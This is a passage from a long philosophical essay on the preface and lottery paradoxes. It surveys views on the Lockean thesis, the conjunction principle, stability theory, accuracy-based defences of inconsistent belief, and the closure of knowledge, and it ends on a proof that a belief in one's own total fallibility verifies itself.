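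The claims also depend on one another differently. Suppose someone holds one of 20 lottery tickets and learns that 18 of the others have lost. Her ticket's chance of losing drops from 0.95 to 0.5. But if Edith learns that 297 of her 299 claims are true, her credence in each of the other two is still 0.99. Learning that another ticket has lost makes it less likely that one's own will lose, whereas learning that another claim in a book is true at worst leaves the probability of the remaining claims unchanged. This is also why a lottery needs only 20 tickets to produce inconsistent beliefs at Edith's threshold, while a book needs 299 independent claims.

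People also speak differently about the two cases. Few people would flatly assert before the draw that a particular ticket will lose, but people readily say that it lost once a newsreader has announced the winning number, even though newsreaders sometimes make mistakes. The encyclopedia's entry explains this by a rule that we should assert only what we know. Authors readily assert the claims in their books because they can cite a document or an observation when asked how they know.

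Makinson adds a practical difference between the lottery and the preface. Ticket holders can suspend judgement until the draw, which seems to do little harm. He thinks it can do more harm than it seems to, because he might say nothing about a friend's ruinous spending on tickets in the feeble hope that one will win. But the draw does eventually come, whereas no comparable event will settle every claim in a history book, and an author who waited for one would never believe anything she wrote.

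Combined with the conjunction principle, the two paradoxes threaten different halves of the Lockean thesis. The lottery suggests that high credence is not *sufficient* for rational belief, because believing each highly probable claim about a ticket leads to a contradiction. The preface suggests that high credence is not *necessary*, because an author who combined her beliefs would believe the whole book, however improbable it was. Cevolani quotes Richard Foley, who called this a "pincer movement" against the thesis. Foley himself kept the thesis and gave up the conjunction principle. Because the cases differ, one could also deny that we may believe a ticket will lose but allow Edith to believe each of her claims. That answer resolves the lottery paradox but doesn't help with the preface.

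### The case for keeping conjunction

Giving up the principle creates a problem for much of our reasoning, which consists of combining beliefs to draw a conclusion that none of them supports alone. If Edith believes that the mayor of 1910 was a brewer, and that every brewer in the town belonged to the guild, she will conclude that the mayor belonged to the guild. If she may not combine the two beliefs, it is unclear why accepting the premises of a valid argument should commit her to its conclusion.

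The philosopher Mark Kaplan applies the point to arguments by *reductio ad absurdum*, in which a critic derives a contradiction from several of an opponent's beliefs. Normally the opponent has to give one up. But if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, he could agree that his beliefs cannot all be true and still keep them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about philosophical method. Philosophers often present a problem as a list of claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true. One such list is that only justified beliefs can justify a belief, that chains of justification are never circular, that they are never infinite, and that some beliefs are justified. Schools of epistemology have formed around the question of which claim to reject, and it would be odd if the best response were to believe all four.

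Planning gives another reason to combine beliefs. Someone arranging a trip may believe that the train will run, that the bus will meet it, and that the hotel has her booking. She makes one plan, which assumes all three. Treating beliefs as settled saves her from calculating the chance of every combination, but it only helps if she can rely on several of them at once. Makinson discusses a "quick and dirty" version of this idea that has appealed to computer scientists working on AI inference. A reasoner with limited time treats every claim above the threshold as certain until something goes wrong, and so combines them freely. He objects that this brings back the lottery paradox if it applies without limit, and that if it has a limit, supporters of the idea haven't said where the limit is.

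David Christensen answered the case for conjunction in his book *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). He mainly proposes that logic constrains rational thinkers through their credences, which must obey the laws of probability, rather than through rules for all-or-nothing beliefs, so he allows rational beliefs to be inconsistent. He also thinks the preface shows how implausible the conjunction principle is for long books. An author who followed it would have to believe her book was free of error. If she also believed that every earlier book in her field contained errors, she would have to conclude that hers was the first without any, though merely believing each of her own claims gives her no reason to think so.

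Deductive arguments are still useful on Christensen's proposal. The laws of probability imply that a person's doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should be no greater than the sum of her doubts about its premises. If Edith has a credence of 0.99 in each of three premises, her credence in whatever follows from them should be at least 0.97. With 100 such premises, the doubts add up to 1, so this rule no longer guarantees a minimum credence above 0.

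The same calculation explains why a *reductio* works. If three beliefs lead to a contradiction, the doubts about them must add up to at least 1, so at least one should have a credence of no more than two thirds, and the opponent cannot remain confident of all three. With the four claims about justification, at least one should have a credence of 0.75 or less. But if it takes 300 premises to reach the contradiction, the doubt about each can be as small as 1 in 300, and nobody has to give up any of them. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that Kyburg could make a less exact form of this reply by appealing to a "scale effect", on which inconsistency is tolerable when spread over many beliefs but not when concentrated in a few.

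Planning seems to fit this pattern too. If each of the trip's three parts has a 0.99 chance of going well, independently of the others, the whole plan has a chance of about 0.97, and the traveller can reasonably ignore the risk. A building project that depends on 100 such parts has a chance of about 0.37, and a sensible builder allows for delays. So the conjunction principle has the benefits people claim for it, but mostly when the conjunctions are short, whereas the principle as stated covers conjunctions of any length.

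### A rule that loses a little each time

Makinson's 2012 paper turns the same facts about probability into a rule of reasoning. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with the methods that compress digital images and lose a little detail each time. Write *d*(*p*) for the doubt about *p*, which is 1 minus the credence in it. Then

*d*(*p* ∧ *q*) = *d*(*p*) + *d*(*q*) − *d*(*p* ∨ *q*),

where *p* ∨ *q* means that at least one of the two is true. The doubt about a conjunction is therefore never more than the sum of the doubts about its parts. George Boole used this kind of bound in 1854, and Ernest Adams applied it to conditional probabilities in 1966. For two of Edith's claims, the doubts are 0.01 and 0.01, the chance that both claims are false is 0.0001, and the doubt about the conjunction is 0.0199.

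The bound holds even if the claims are not independent, so Edith's credence in the conjunction of any five of her claims is at least 0.95. By contrast, some other ways of extending an inference can fail completely in one step. A traveller may be almost certain that the 10.15 will arrive on time, given that it left on time. If she adds the information that a bridge further along the line has collapsed, her credence can drop to nearly zero. Makinson argues that conjunction is much safer because the loss at each step is limited and calculable in advance. He recommends using the rule in moderation, starting from premises well above the threshold.

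The rule doesn't tell Edith what to do about her inconsistent beliefs, and Makinson considers her options separately. She could drop the preface, but her past mistakes still count against that. She could cut claims until she could believe that no error remained, but at her threshold that would reduce a book of 299 claims to five. Or she could check every claim again, which he recommends as long as the time and effort are bearable. After that, he thinks she may tolerate the inconsistency if every inconsistent subset of her beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would be burdensome. A long book meets both conditions, but a short argument that leads to a contradiction fails the first.

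The legal scholar Kevin Clermont doesn't accept that conjunctions lose support. He argues that uncertainty due to our limited knowledge doesn't follow the multiplication rule for chances, and favours the rule that Olin considered, on which a conjunction is as probable as its least probable part. Edith could then give a credence of 0.99 to all her claims together and keep the conjunction principle. But if one in every hundred claims like Edith's is false, and the errors occur independently, only about 37 per cent of her books of 100 claims will be free of error. If she had a credence of 0.99 that each book was flawless, she would be wrong far more often than she expected, whatever the source of her uncertainty.

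### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to show that we can have both the Lockean thesis and the conjunction principle if we choose the threshold carefully. His stability theory, developed in papers from 2013 onwards, begins with the idea that a rational belief should survive new information. A claim is stable for a person if her credence in it would stay above one half after she learned anything that was compatible with the claim and that she had not already ruled out. She picks a stable claim as the strongest thing she believes, and believes exactly what follows from it.

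Suppose Edith is unsure what the mayor of 1910 did for a living. Her credences are 0.54 that he was a brewer, 0.34 that he was a baker, 0.08 that he was a butcher and 0.04 that he was a cooper. If her threshold were 0.90, she would believe that he was not a cooper (0.96) and that he was not a butcher (0.92). But she would not believe that he was neither a cooper nor a butcher (0.88), so the conjunction principle would fail.

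The claim "he was a brewer or a baker" is stable. Of the things she could learn that are compatible with it, the one that would lower her credence in it most is that he was not a brewer. Her credence that he was a baker would then be 0.34/0.46, or about 0.74, still above one half. If she makes this claim her strongest belief, her threshold becomes 0.88, her credence in the claim. She now believes that he was not a cooper, that he was not a butcher and that he was neither. She believes exactly those claims in which her credence is at least 0.88, and her beliefs are consistent and closed under logic.

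The threshold of 0.88 depends on the details of Edith's credences, which is a drawback when she turns to her book. Suppose it contains 100 independent claims and she distinguishes every possible pattern of truth and error among them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and even the most probable one, in which all the claims are true, has a credence of only 0.366. "All the claims are true" is therefore not stable. "The bridge opened in 1871" is not stable either, despite its credence of 0.99, because she could learn something that rules out every pattern in which it is true except a very improbable one. With these credences, the strongest stable claim is only that not all 100 claims are false.

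Edith can believe more if she asks a less detailed question, such as how many errors the book contains. Her credence that it has at most three is about 0.98, and this claim is stable. If she learned that there were at least three errors, she would still have a credence of about 0.77 that there were exactly three. She can therefore believe that at least 97 of her claims are true. This is close to the answer that Leitgeb gave to the preface paradox in 2014. In his view, an author who publishes a great many statements doesn't express a belief that they are all true, but only that the vast majority of them are. Cevolani spells this out for a book with four claims, of which the author believes that at least three are true:

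(*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂ ∧ *b*₃) ∨ (*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂ ∧ *b*₄) ∨ (*b*₁ ∧ *b*₃ ∧ *b*₄) ∨ (*b*₂ ∧ *b*₃ ∧ *b*₄).

This is consistent with the belief that at least one of the four is false, so the preface causes no trouble.

However, the formula doesn't commit the author to *b*₁ or any other particular claim. Cevolani objects that it gives too little information about the subject of the book, and Lissia and Sprenger agree that this makes the solution unsatisfactory. A reader who wants to know when the bridge opened learns nothing from being told that the author believes at least 97 of 100 unspecified statements. Leitgeb can reply that belief depends on context. If someone asks Edith only about the bridge, the only possibilities are that it opened in 1871 or that it didn't, and she can believe that it did. It is still odd that she loses this belief when someone asks about the rest of the book, since she has learned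 nothing about the bridge.

Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, grants that the theory reconciles consistent beliefs, probabilistic credences and a threshold for belief, but argues that it doesn't capture the ordinary notion of belief. Many philosophers think that we should not believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, or anything else, on purely statistical evidence, yet a stable high credence can rest on such evidence. Staffel concludes that supporters of the theory must either admit that they are describing something other than ordinary belief or add further conditions, which would then provide the whole explanation.

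Cevolani's own solution is that Edith can believe the conjunction without having high credence in it. She aims to get as close as possible to the whole truth about the town, so each true claim counts in favour of her book and each false one counts φ times as much against it. Adding an independent claim then improves the book's expected closeness to the truth whenever her credence in the claim is above φ/(φ + 1). Even if an error counts 19 times as much as a truth, this threshold is 0.95, so every one of her claims is worth adding. Cevolani concludes that she rationally believes the conjunction of all 299, although it is probably false, and that her preface only acknowledges this, without expressing a belief that the conjunction is false. He expects most readers to be uncomfortable with believing something that one is fairly sure is false. The calculation gives Edith a good reason to publish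 the book, but she can have that reason and still believe that the book contains an error.

### The paradox without conjunction

Those who reject the conjunction principle usually hope to keep other rules of reasoning. But Lissia and Sprenger show that the paradox also arises with modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*". They apply the rule to beliefs, so that if it is rational to believe *p* and rational to believe *p* → *q*, it is rational to believe *q*. The arrow is the material conditional, so *p* → *q* means only that *p* is false or *q* is true.

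The short book about the bridge, the mill and the mayor makes three claims, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The statement that at least one of them is false is logically equivalent to *s*₁ → (*s*₂ → ¬*s*₃). The author's beliefs lead to a contradiction as follows.

1. *B*(*s*₁ → (*s*₂ → ¬*s*₃)). This is the belief in the preface.
2. *B*(*s*₂ → ¬*s*₃), from line 1 and *Bs*₁ by modus ponens.
3. *B*¬*s*₃, from line 2 and *Bs*₂ by modus ponens.
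4. *Bs*₃, because the author believes each claim in the book.

Lines 3 and 4 explicitly contradict each other, and the author never combined two beliefs into one. The argument works for a book of any length, because each use of modus ponens removes one claim from the list in which she expects an error.

Edith's numbers show why the Lockean thesis doesn't support this rule either. Her credence that at least one of 299 claims is false is about 0.9505, just above the threshold, and her credence in the first claim is 0.99. By modus ponens she should believe that at least one of the other 298 is false. But her credence in this is about 0.94996, just below the threshold, so by the Lockean thesis she doesn't believe it. Modus ponens still never leads from truths to a falsehood, but like conjunction it can lead from two claims that are probable enough to believe to one that is not. Anyone who gives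 up the conjunction principle because small doubts accumulate has the same reason to give up this rule, and will then have to say which inferences are still acceptable.

Lissia and Sprenger propose restricting conjunction and modus ponens instead of abandoning them. A person may combine her beliefs in *p* and *q* unless she already believes that *p* and *q* are not both true, and modus ponens has a similar restriction. High credence is still sufficient for belief but no longer necessary. The preface writer can combine most of her claims but stops before she reaches a contradiction, because she already believes that they are not all true.

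The restriction blocks the derivation, but it permits some very improbable beliefs. Unless Edith already believes that there is an error among the first 298 claims, she will keep combining them until she believes that all 298 are true, though her credence in that is just over 0.05. The proposal also has a strange consequence for lotteries. Suppose a person believes of each of 1,000 tickets that it will lose, and never believes anything less probable than its negation. Under the restricted rules, she must believe that any group of more than 500 tickets contains the winner. Lissia and Sprenger think this is reasonable when the evidence is purely statistical. But she would then believe that the winner is among tickets 1 to 501 and also among tickets 500 to 1,000, although the two groups share only tickets 500 and 501, and she believes that each of those will lose.

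## Whether a rational author's beliefs are inconsistent

Lissia and Sprenger's restrictions keep the author from reaching an explicit contradiction, but she still believes every claim in her book while believing that one of them is false. The same is true on Kyburg's and Christensen's views. Some philosophers argue that a rational person can knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs like these. Others argue that a sensible author's beliefs are consistent, and that the paradox comes from misdescribing them.

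### A hundred letters

The consistency principle requires a person's rational beliefs to be jointly consistent. In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) rejects the principle, but first tries to settle what sort of belief it concerns. If belief is just high credence, it is easy to have inconsistent beliefs, as Edith's 299 claims showed, but a critic can reply that belief is more than that.

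Littlejohn looks for this stronger attitude in people's emotions. Someone who hopes that the dog is in the yard and someone who is pleased that it is there both want it there, but only the second believes that it is. Being upset about something differs from fearing it in the same way. This kind of belief takes more than a high credence. Suppose Aunt Agnes writes that she saw Uncle Vic join an attack on a prison guard. Her reader can reasonably be disappointed in Vic. Now suppose the reader has no letter and knows only that Vic was in a prison yard where all the prisoners except one attacked the guard. If the yard was crowded enough, the reader's credence in Vic's guilt should be higher than the letter would make it, but most philosophers who discuss such cases think it would be unreasonable to blame him on the odds alone.

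In Littlejohn's main example, a person receives 100 letters from different relatives, each reporting a different death. The relatives are reliable, so each letter makes it reasonable to grieve and therefore to believe the report. If her credence in each report is 0.95 and the reports are independent, she should expect about five to be false, and the chance that all 100 are true is about 0.6 per cent. Littlejohn nevertheless argues that only a sceptic would forbid her to believe them all.

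A reliable informant then tells her that exactly one letter is wrong. Her 100 beliefs and the informant's claim cannot all be true. Refusing to believe the informant would be dogmatic, and giving up only a few of the reports would be arbitrary. Giving up all 100 seems far too sceptical, because she expected five errors and there is only one, so her credence in each report should *rise* from 0.95 to 0.99. It would be strange if she could grieve for Vic while she expected five errors but had to stop when she learned there was only one.

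A defender of consistency could answer that believing outright that there is an error undermines the other beliefs in a way that merely expecting errors doesn't. Littlejohn asks why it should. Doubt normally makes a belief irrational by making it too likely to be false, but each of these beliefs has become less likely to be false. The size of the set matters here, as it did in the reply to New, because if there were only two letters, the reader should give up both beliefs.

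Martin Smith defends consistency with a legal example. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that one of them paid. Smith says that a court must not convict all 100, because it would knowingly convict an innocent person, even though it wouldn't know which one. By the same reasoning, believing all 100 letters would amount to knowingly believing a falsehood. Littlejohn replies that philosophers disagree about whether it matters morally that a victim can be identified. Suppose there are two ways of destroying a dangerous comet. One will certainly cause Bob to lose his arm, and the other will release dust that kills one random person among 40 million Californians. Some moral philosophers compare people's complaints only one at a time. On their view, Bob's complaint is stronger than any Californian's, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk. If beliefs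 work the same way, the reader should consider each letter separately, and for each one believing is better than suspending judgement.

Littlejohn describes this moral view without endorsing it, and many people will reject it, but the reader of the letters doesn't need it. A false conviction wrongs the person convicted, whereas one false belief among 100 may wrong nobody, so a rule against false convictions doesn't automatically apply to false beliefs.

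### Counting errors

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson defend inconsistent beliefs with a different argument, based on counting errors. In *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, Siscoe traces this approach to James Joyce, who argued for rules about credences on the grounds that it is valuable to represent the world accurately. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson extends the idea to outright beliefs, which are traditionally required to be consistent.

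On the new test, a set of beliefs is faulty if some other set of opinions on the same questions would contain fewer errors in some possible situations and more in none. The short book's author, who wrote about the bridge, the mill and the mayor, has opinions on four questions: whether each of her three claims is true, and whether at least one is false. The table shows how many errors she makes and how many she would make if she reversed one of her opinions.

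| What is the case | Her actual beliefs | If she believed that the book had no errors | If she believed that the claim about the mayor was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the claim about the mayor is false | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the claim about the bridge is false | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the claim about the mill is false | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each alternative does better in one row and worse in others, and no other combination of opinions could do at least as well as hers in every row. In the last three rows, each with exactly one false claim, she makes three errors in total. If she reversed her opinion of any one claim, she would be wrong about it in two of these rows instead of one. If she reversed her opinion of the preface, she would be wrong about it in all three instead of none. Every change therefore raises the total, which means more errors in at least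 one row. By this test her beliefs are not faulty, even though they are inconsistent.

The table has no option for her to suspend judgement. Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* describes a game from Richard Foley that we can extend to include this option. A player knows that nine of ten cups each cover a pea. She bets "pea" or "no pea" on every cup, winning $1 for each correct bet and losing $1 for each wrong one. Her best strategy is to bet "pea" every time, which guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. If she could pass on one cup, she would make $9 if that cup was empty and $7 otherwise, for an average of only $7.20.

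The result depends on how bad an error is. If each wrong bet cost $20, betting on all ten cups would lose $11 for certain, and she would do better not to bet. Believing ten such claims is better than believing none only if one false belief is less bad than nine true ones together are good. For a list of 196 capitals with a single mistake, leaving the sheet blank would be equally good only if the false belief were 195 times as bad as a true one is good. Someone who cared that much about avoiding error would have to give up most of her other beliefs too.

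Believing an explicit contradiction does badly on the same scoring. Exactly one of *p* and ¬*p* is true, so if a false belief lowers the score even slightly more than a true belief raises it, a person who believes both would always score higher by believing neither. The accuracy argument can therefore allow the author's inconsistent beliefs without allowing explicit contradictions.

Clarke accepts that aiming at the truth doesn't always require consistency, but he calls that aim a "shallow" reason for wanting to be consistent. His deeper reason is that valid arguments seem to have force because anyone who believes the premises and denies the conclusion is inconsistent. Christensen's rule about adding up doubts explains much of this force, though it allows a person to resist arguments with very many premises. Clarke would prefer to show that the author's beliefs are consistent.

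### Whether belief changes with the context

Clarke imagines a historian, Jennifer, who gives lectures based on her book. Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance. He argues that because she believes each of her claims, she thinks they are all true and has therefore claimed to have made no errors. Clarke finds this absurd. Jennifer can reasonably reply that she never discussed whether all her claims were correct, and that she would have said no if she had. Clarke thinks this reply is better than admitting that her beliefs are inconsistent but insisting that they are still rational, and he concludes that they are probably not inconsistent.

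This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who rejects the conjunction principle can explain Jennifer's reply equally well. On that view, she believes each claim but not their conjunction, so Socrates is wrong to attribute the conjunction to her, though her beliefs could still be inconsistent.

Clarke explains this with a theory he calls sensitivism, on which what a person believes depends on which possibilities she is taking seriously at the time. She ranks all the possibilities she recognises by how plausible she finds them. A context contains only the possibilities she currently takes seriously, and she believes *p* in that context if *p* is true in all the most plausible possibilities in it.

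Suppose the author of the book about the town recognises five possibilities. In the first, all three of her claims are true. In the second, a rival historian is right that the bridge opened in 1874. In the other three, she has made an ordinary slip about the bridge, the mill or the mayor, respectively. She ranks the three slips as equally plausible and the most plausible overall, followed by the whole book being correct, and then her rival's view.

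While writing about the bridge, she considers only her account and her rival's. Hers is more plausible, so she believes that the bridge opened in 1871. When she writes the preface, she also takes seriously the possibility that she has made mistakes. The three slips are now the most plausible possibilities. At least one claim is false in each of them, so she believes that the book contains an error. But she no longer believes that the bridge opened in 1871, because in one of these possibilities it didn't. Her plausibility ranking hasn't changed, and she has never held inconsistent beliefs in a single context. Clarke thinks respect for valid arguments requires only this consistency within each context, because people consider the premises of an argument together.

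This is a plausible account of someone who writes the chapters of a long book over several years and adds the preface at the end. It works less well for the pub quiz contestant, who can look at 196 answers on one sheet while remembering that she has never produced a perfect list. Clarke replies that in such cases evidence of an error undermines the individual beliefs, so the contestant should believe only that each answer is *probably* right. He supports this with an example in which two basketball teams are about to play each other and draws are extremely rare. One expert says that team A won't win, and another says that team B won't win. Jennifer should not believe both predictions while also believing that one is wrong.

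She shouldn't, but evidence of an error does this much damage only when there are very few claims, and the contestant has 196. Clarke also points out that authors seldom add such disclaimers to journal articles, which are short enough to consider all at once. But short works also contain fewer errors, so we would expect this even if he were wrong.

The letters also raise a difficulty for Clarke's view, on which a reader would stop believing that Vic was dead while she was thinking about the one false letter, and would start again when she thought about something else. People's attention often shifts like this, and it would be odd for grief to become reasonable or unreasonable each time. Clarke's theory may describe what people are willing to assert at a given moment better than it describes the lasting belief that makes grief reasonable.

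### The limited thinker and the ideal one

A 2025 argument for the author's consistency uses a dilemma about what sort of thinker she is. The demand for consistency rests on the assumption that all of a person's beliefs belong to one system, which Ramsey compared to a map by which we steer. This assumption seems doubtful for human beings. A television viewer may be unable to recall Joey's surname in *Friends*, yet immediately answer "yes" when asked if it is Tribbiani. A student who reads that a storm has cancelled his classes may set off for the gym, find it shut because of the storm, and feel foolish for not expecting this. These examples suggest that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and use different ones in different situations.

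If the author is a limited thinker of this kind, the argument goes, the demand for consistency doesn't apply to her, so she doesn't violate it. If she is instead an ideal thinker, with perfect logic, unlimited memory and access to all her beliefs at once, she can consider every claim together with her evidence for it, and has no reason to believe that the book contains an error. An ordinary person with a book of only two sentences would be in the same position. So the author doesn't rationally violate a requirement that applies to her, whether she is limited or ideal.

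The first half of the dilemma doesn't show that a human author's beliefs are consistent. Beliefs in separate compartments may still be inconsistent, just as an ambulance exempt from the speed limit may still be exceeding it. At most, it shows that the author is not at fault for holding them, which is what people who think inconsistency can be rational already say.

The second half of the argument confuses perfect reasoning with perfect sources. If one in every hundred entries in a parish register is wrong, a thinker with unlimited memory who has relied on 299 entries should expect about three errors. A defender could reply that taking such doubts seriously leads to scepticism, since we would also have to doubt that the furniture was still in a room we had just left. But the author's doubt rests on good evidence of an ordinary rate of error, not on a far-fetched possibility such as thieves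 emptying the room in seconds. The same evidence also supports her belief in each entry.

The contestant can see all 196 answers on her sheet and compare them with her final remark that at least one is wrong, so the inconsistency doesn't depend on compartments in her memory. An ideal contestant who had learned the capitals from the same sources, and had the same record of mistakes, would still have reason to make that remark. She couldn't find the wrong answer by reasoning better, because the names of capitals don't follow from one another.

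### What a preface expresses

Philosophers often introduce the paradox by inferring what authors believe from what they write. An author can reasonably write that there are bound to be errors in his book, and people should assert only what they rationally believe, so the author must rationally believe that there are errors in it. Kim rejects this inference because of words like "surely" and "bound to". Some languages have markers that show where a speaker got his information. In Wintu, a language of northern California, a speaker can add a word to "I am drunk" to show that he heard this from other people. Kim thinks that "surely" plays a similar role for authors and for Bill, the physics student, by marking an appeal to evidence they don't have.

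Such evidence is a poor basis for belief, partly because nothing seems to count against it. Bill could read about one success of quantum mechanics after another and still say that the theory is surely false. Kim thinks such a preface can still be reasonable, because it may be meant to invite criticism. He contrasts it with the preface to the *Tractatus*, in which Wittgenstein calls the truth of the book's thoughts "unassailable and definitive" and so gives readers little encouragement to argue.

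Kim gives a separate explanation of why some authors write that their books *probably* contain errors. A person can believe two things equally firmly but expect to revise one of them sooner. An author's belief in the conjunction of all her claims is the one most exposed to new evidence, since a mistake in any claim would overturn it. When she says that she is probably wrong, she may mean only that this belief is unlikely to last. On this reading, she still believes that the whole book is true.

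The contestant's remark doesn't fit either explanation. She makes the claim without qualification, and her earlier answer sheets already give her evidence for it. New evidence could also count against her conclusion. If she rechecked the sheets and found that most of the marks against her were the examiner's mistakes, she would have much less reason to expect an error tonight.

Kim's comparison with lottery tickets would mean that the quiz contestant is not entitled to believe any of her answers. Littlejohn's contrast between the letter and the prison yard is a reason to reject this. Her belief about Tirana rests on her memory of an expert's list, much as the belief about Vic rests on a letter from Agnes. Only her final remark rests on her record. So if the comparison with lotteries defeats any of her beliefs, it should defeat the one she states in that remark, not her 196 answers. A critic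 could use this to deny that she rationally believes the remark, but we can change the case so that the quizmaster tells her that exactly one answer is wrong. She then has testimony for that too.

### Accepting a list as close to the truth

Cevolani's proposal that the author believes her whole book, as her best approximation to the truth, would also make her beliefs consistent. It relies on distinguishing two views of human fallibility. Weak fallibilists say that our beliefs are uncertain but probably true. Strong fallibilists, such as Karl Popper, say that our theories are typically false but can be close to the truth. Newton's theory, for example, is false, but it seems closer to the whole truth than the statement that planets orbit the sun, which is true but contains little information.

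Suppose one of the contestant's answers is wrong and, as in Edith's case, an error counts 19 times as much as a truth. On Cevolani's measure, which divides the total by the number of questions, her list scores (195 − 19)/196, or about 0.898, compared with 1 for a perfect list and 0 for a blank sheet. Leaving out an answer at random would raise her score in the unlikely event that it was the wrong one, but would lower her expected score to about 0.893. She therefore has good reason to hand in all 196 answers even if she is certain that one is false.

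As with Edith's book, a good reason to hand in the list need not be a reason to *believe* that every answer is right. The contestant would refuse an even bet on a perfect score.

One could say instead that she accepts the list without believing it, as an engineer may accept Newton's theory to design a bridge. Cevolani replies that the engineer's purpose is practical, whereas his author is trying to get as close as possible to the truth, so there is no reason to deny that she believes what she accepts. But the contestant may have two aims that both concern truth. She may want the list that comes closest to the full truth about the world's capitals, and she may also want to know whether it is completely correct. Her list serves the first aim, and her final remark serves the second. If she believes each answer as well as the final remark, her beliefs are still inconsistent, however close her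 list is to the truth.

### If the author knows every claim

A rational belief can be false, but nobody can know something false, so what a person knows is always consistent. The paradox still arises for knowledge if knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that anyone who knows several claims is in a position to know whatever follows from them. Suppose Edith's latest book happens to contain no errors and she knows each claim in it. If she also knows that her list of the claims is complete, she can deduce, and so come to know, that the book is free of error. Yet every earlier book of hers contained mistakes, and she has done nothing to rule out mistakes in this one except put her claims together.

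Hong (2023) develops the problem in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* with the example of a writer, Xin, who fills a book with claims she thinks she knows. She suspects that several are false, but God tells her that exactly one is. If she knows all the true claims and knows that only one claim is false, she can deduce which one it is. This seems absurd, because nothing she has learned indicates which claim is false.

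Hong agrees that the news of an error could destroy some of Xin's knowledge if her book were short, but finds this implausible for a long book. With three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, learning that exactly one is false lowers the probability of each to about 0.67. With 1,000 such claims, it raises the probability of each to 0.999. Hong compares Xin to someone who has asked 1,000 reliable friends whether they are coming to a party. It would be odd to know that John is coming while suspecting that several friends will change their minds, and then to lose this knowledge on learning that only one will.

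The party is much like the case of the letters, but Littlejohn draws a different conclusion. He thinks the reader can know the 99 true reports even after she learns that one letter is wrong. Suppose the false letter is the one reporting Alice's death. If knowledge is closed under deduction, the reader can work out that Alice is alive. *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* presents a related problem that doesn't depend on what she can deduce. Some philosophers, following Timothy Williamson, hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence. If the reader knows the 99 true reports, their conjunction also has a probability of 1. So does the claim that one of the 100 reports is false. The probability that Alice is alive must therefore be 1, although the informant said nothing about her. If it is still rational to believe Alice's letter, it is rational to believe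 something with a probability of 0. Anyone who agrees with Littlejohn about the letters therefore has good reason to accept that people can know things that are less than certain on their evidence.

Williamson's view would also allow Xin to be certain that all her true claims are true, because it treats everything she knows as part of her evidence. Hong objects that this makes further evidence pointless. Suppose Anne has examined 1,000 emeralds and knows that all emeralds are green, and Bill has examined those and 1,000 more. Bill seems to have more evidence, but if Anne's conclusion is already part of her evidence, it cannot become more probable for her. Sean Donahue proposes that an author can know that her book is free of error even though her evidence suggests otherwise, and that she is merely unreasonable to believe it. Hong replies that if someone believes the number of stars is odd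 because he likes odd numbers, and he happens to be right, we could then say that he too knows it and is merely unreasonable.

Hong's own answer keeps closure and denies that there is any single context in which Xin knows all the true claims in her book. He argues that the meaning of "knows" depends on the question under discussion, which divides the possibilities into answers. Roughly, Xin knows the true answer if it is more than ten times as probable as any rival and has a probability of at least about 0.91. She can know that the first claim in her book is true when that is the question, and the same goes for the second claim. Closure holds for what she knows relative to a single question, but there is no question relative to which she knows every true claim, because their conjunction is too improbable.

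This answer has a surprising result when applied to the pub quiz. Suppose the quizmaster tells the contestant that exactly one of her 196 answers is wrong. The probability that any *k* chosen answers are all correct is then 1 − *k*/196. This is more than ten times the probability that one of them is wrong only if *k* is 17 or less. She can know that Tirana is the capital of Albania when that is the question, and can know up to 17 answers together. But there is no context in which she knows 18 together, even though she correctly remembers 195.

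Hong accepts this kind of consequence and states it generally: "We do not know a lot." He softens it by noting that we can still truly say that Jill knows a lot about physics. Just as "every reporter went to a local bar" can mean that each went to a bar in a different neighbourhood, this can mean that Jill knows each of many facts relative to its own question. Hong treats rational belief the same way, so an author can rationally believe each of her claims in some context but cannot rationally believe all of them in a single context.

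The alternative is to give up closure. Hong considers this too great a loss and repeats Saul Kripke's joke about a person who reasons perfectly and then exclaims, "Oh no, I've just committed the fallacy of logical deduction!" The joke is most convincing when the argument is short. To deduce which of her answers is wrong, the contestant would need 195 premises as well as the quizmaster's word, and each answer has a 1 in 196 chance of being the wrong one. Those chances add up to 195/196, so someone who grants that she knows all 195 true answers can explain why she still isn't in a position to know that the remaining one is false.

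## Believing that one of all one's beliefs is false

Anyone who thinks the contestant is rational has to reject or restrict the principles for combining beliefs, because they would otherwise allow her to infer that Kabul is not the capital of Afghanistan. Williams tries to avoid that dispute by considering everything a person believes instead of a list of claims. He argues that total modesty can be rational even if the principles are correct.

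Ruth's evidence for total modesty is her record of past mistakes. She reasons from the whole collections of beliefs she held at earlier ages to her present collection, without mentioning the methods that produced them, so Williams thinks her induction also avoids Olin's objection about tea leaves. The record supports two slightly different conclusions, depending on whether Ruth's new belief counts as one of the beliefs it describes.

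### Leaving the modest belief out

Suppose Ruth concludes that at least one of her *other* beliefs is false. If she is right, at least one of the others is false. If she is wrong, which would take extraordinary luck, the others are all true and this modest belief is her only false one. So her beliefs cannot all be true, but the modest one is not guaranteed to be true.

Williams adds that "my other beliefs" must refer to the beliefs Ruth actually has, just as "these" refers to the answers the contestant actually gave. If it meant "whatever else I might have believed", the modesty statement could be true even if all her beliefs about Tirana, the farm and everything else were true, since she might also have believed, falsely, that whales are fish.

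### Including it

Now suppose Ruth concludes that among all her beliefs, *including this one*, at least one is false. Call this statement M. We can prove briefly that M is self-verifying.

1. Ruth believes M.
2. Suppose that M is false.
3. Then none of her beliefs is false, so they are all true.
4. M is one of her beliefs, so M is true.
5. This contradicts line 2, so M is true after all.

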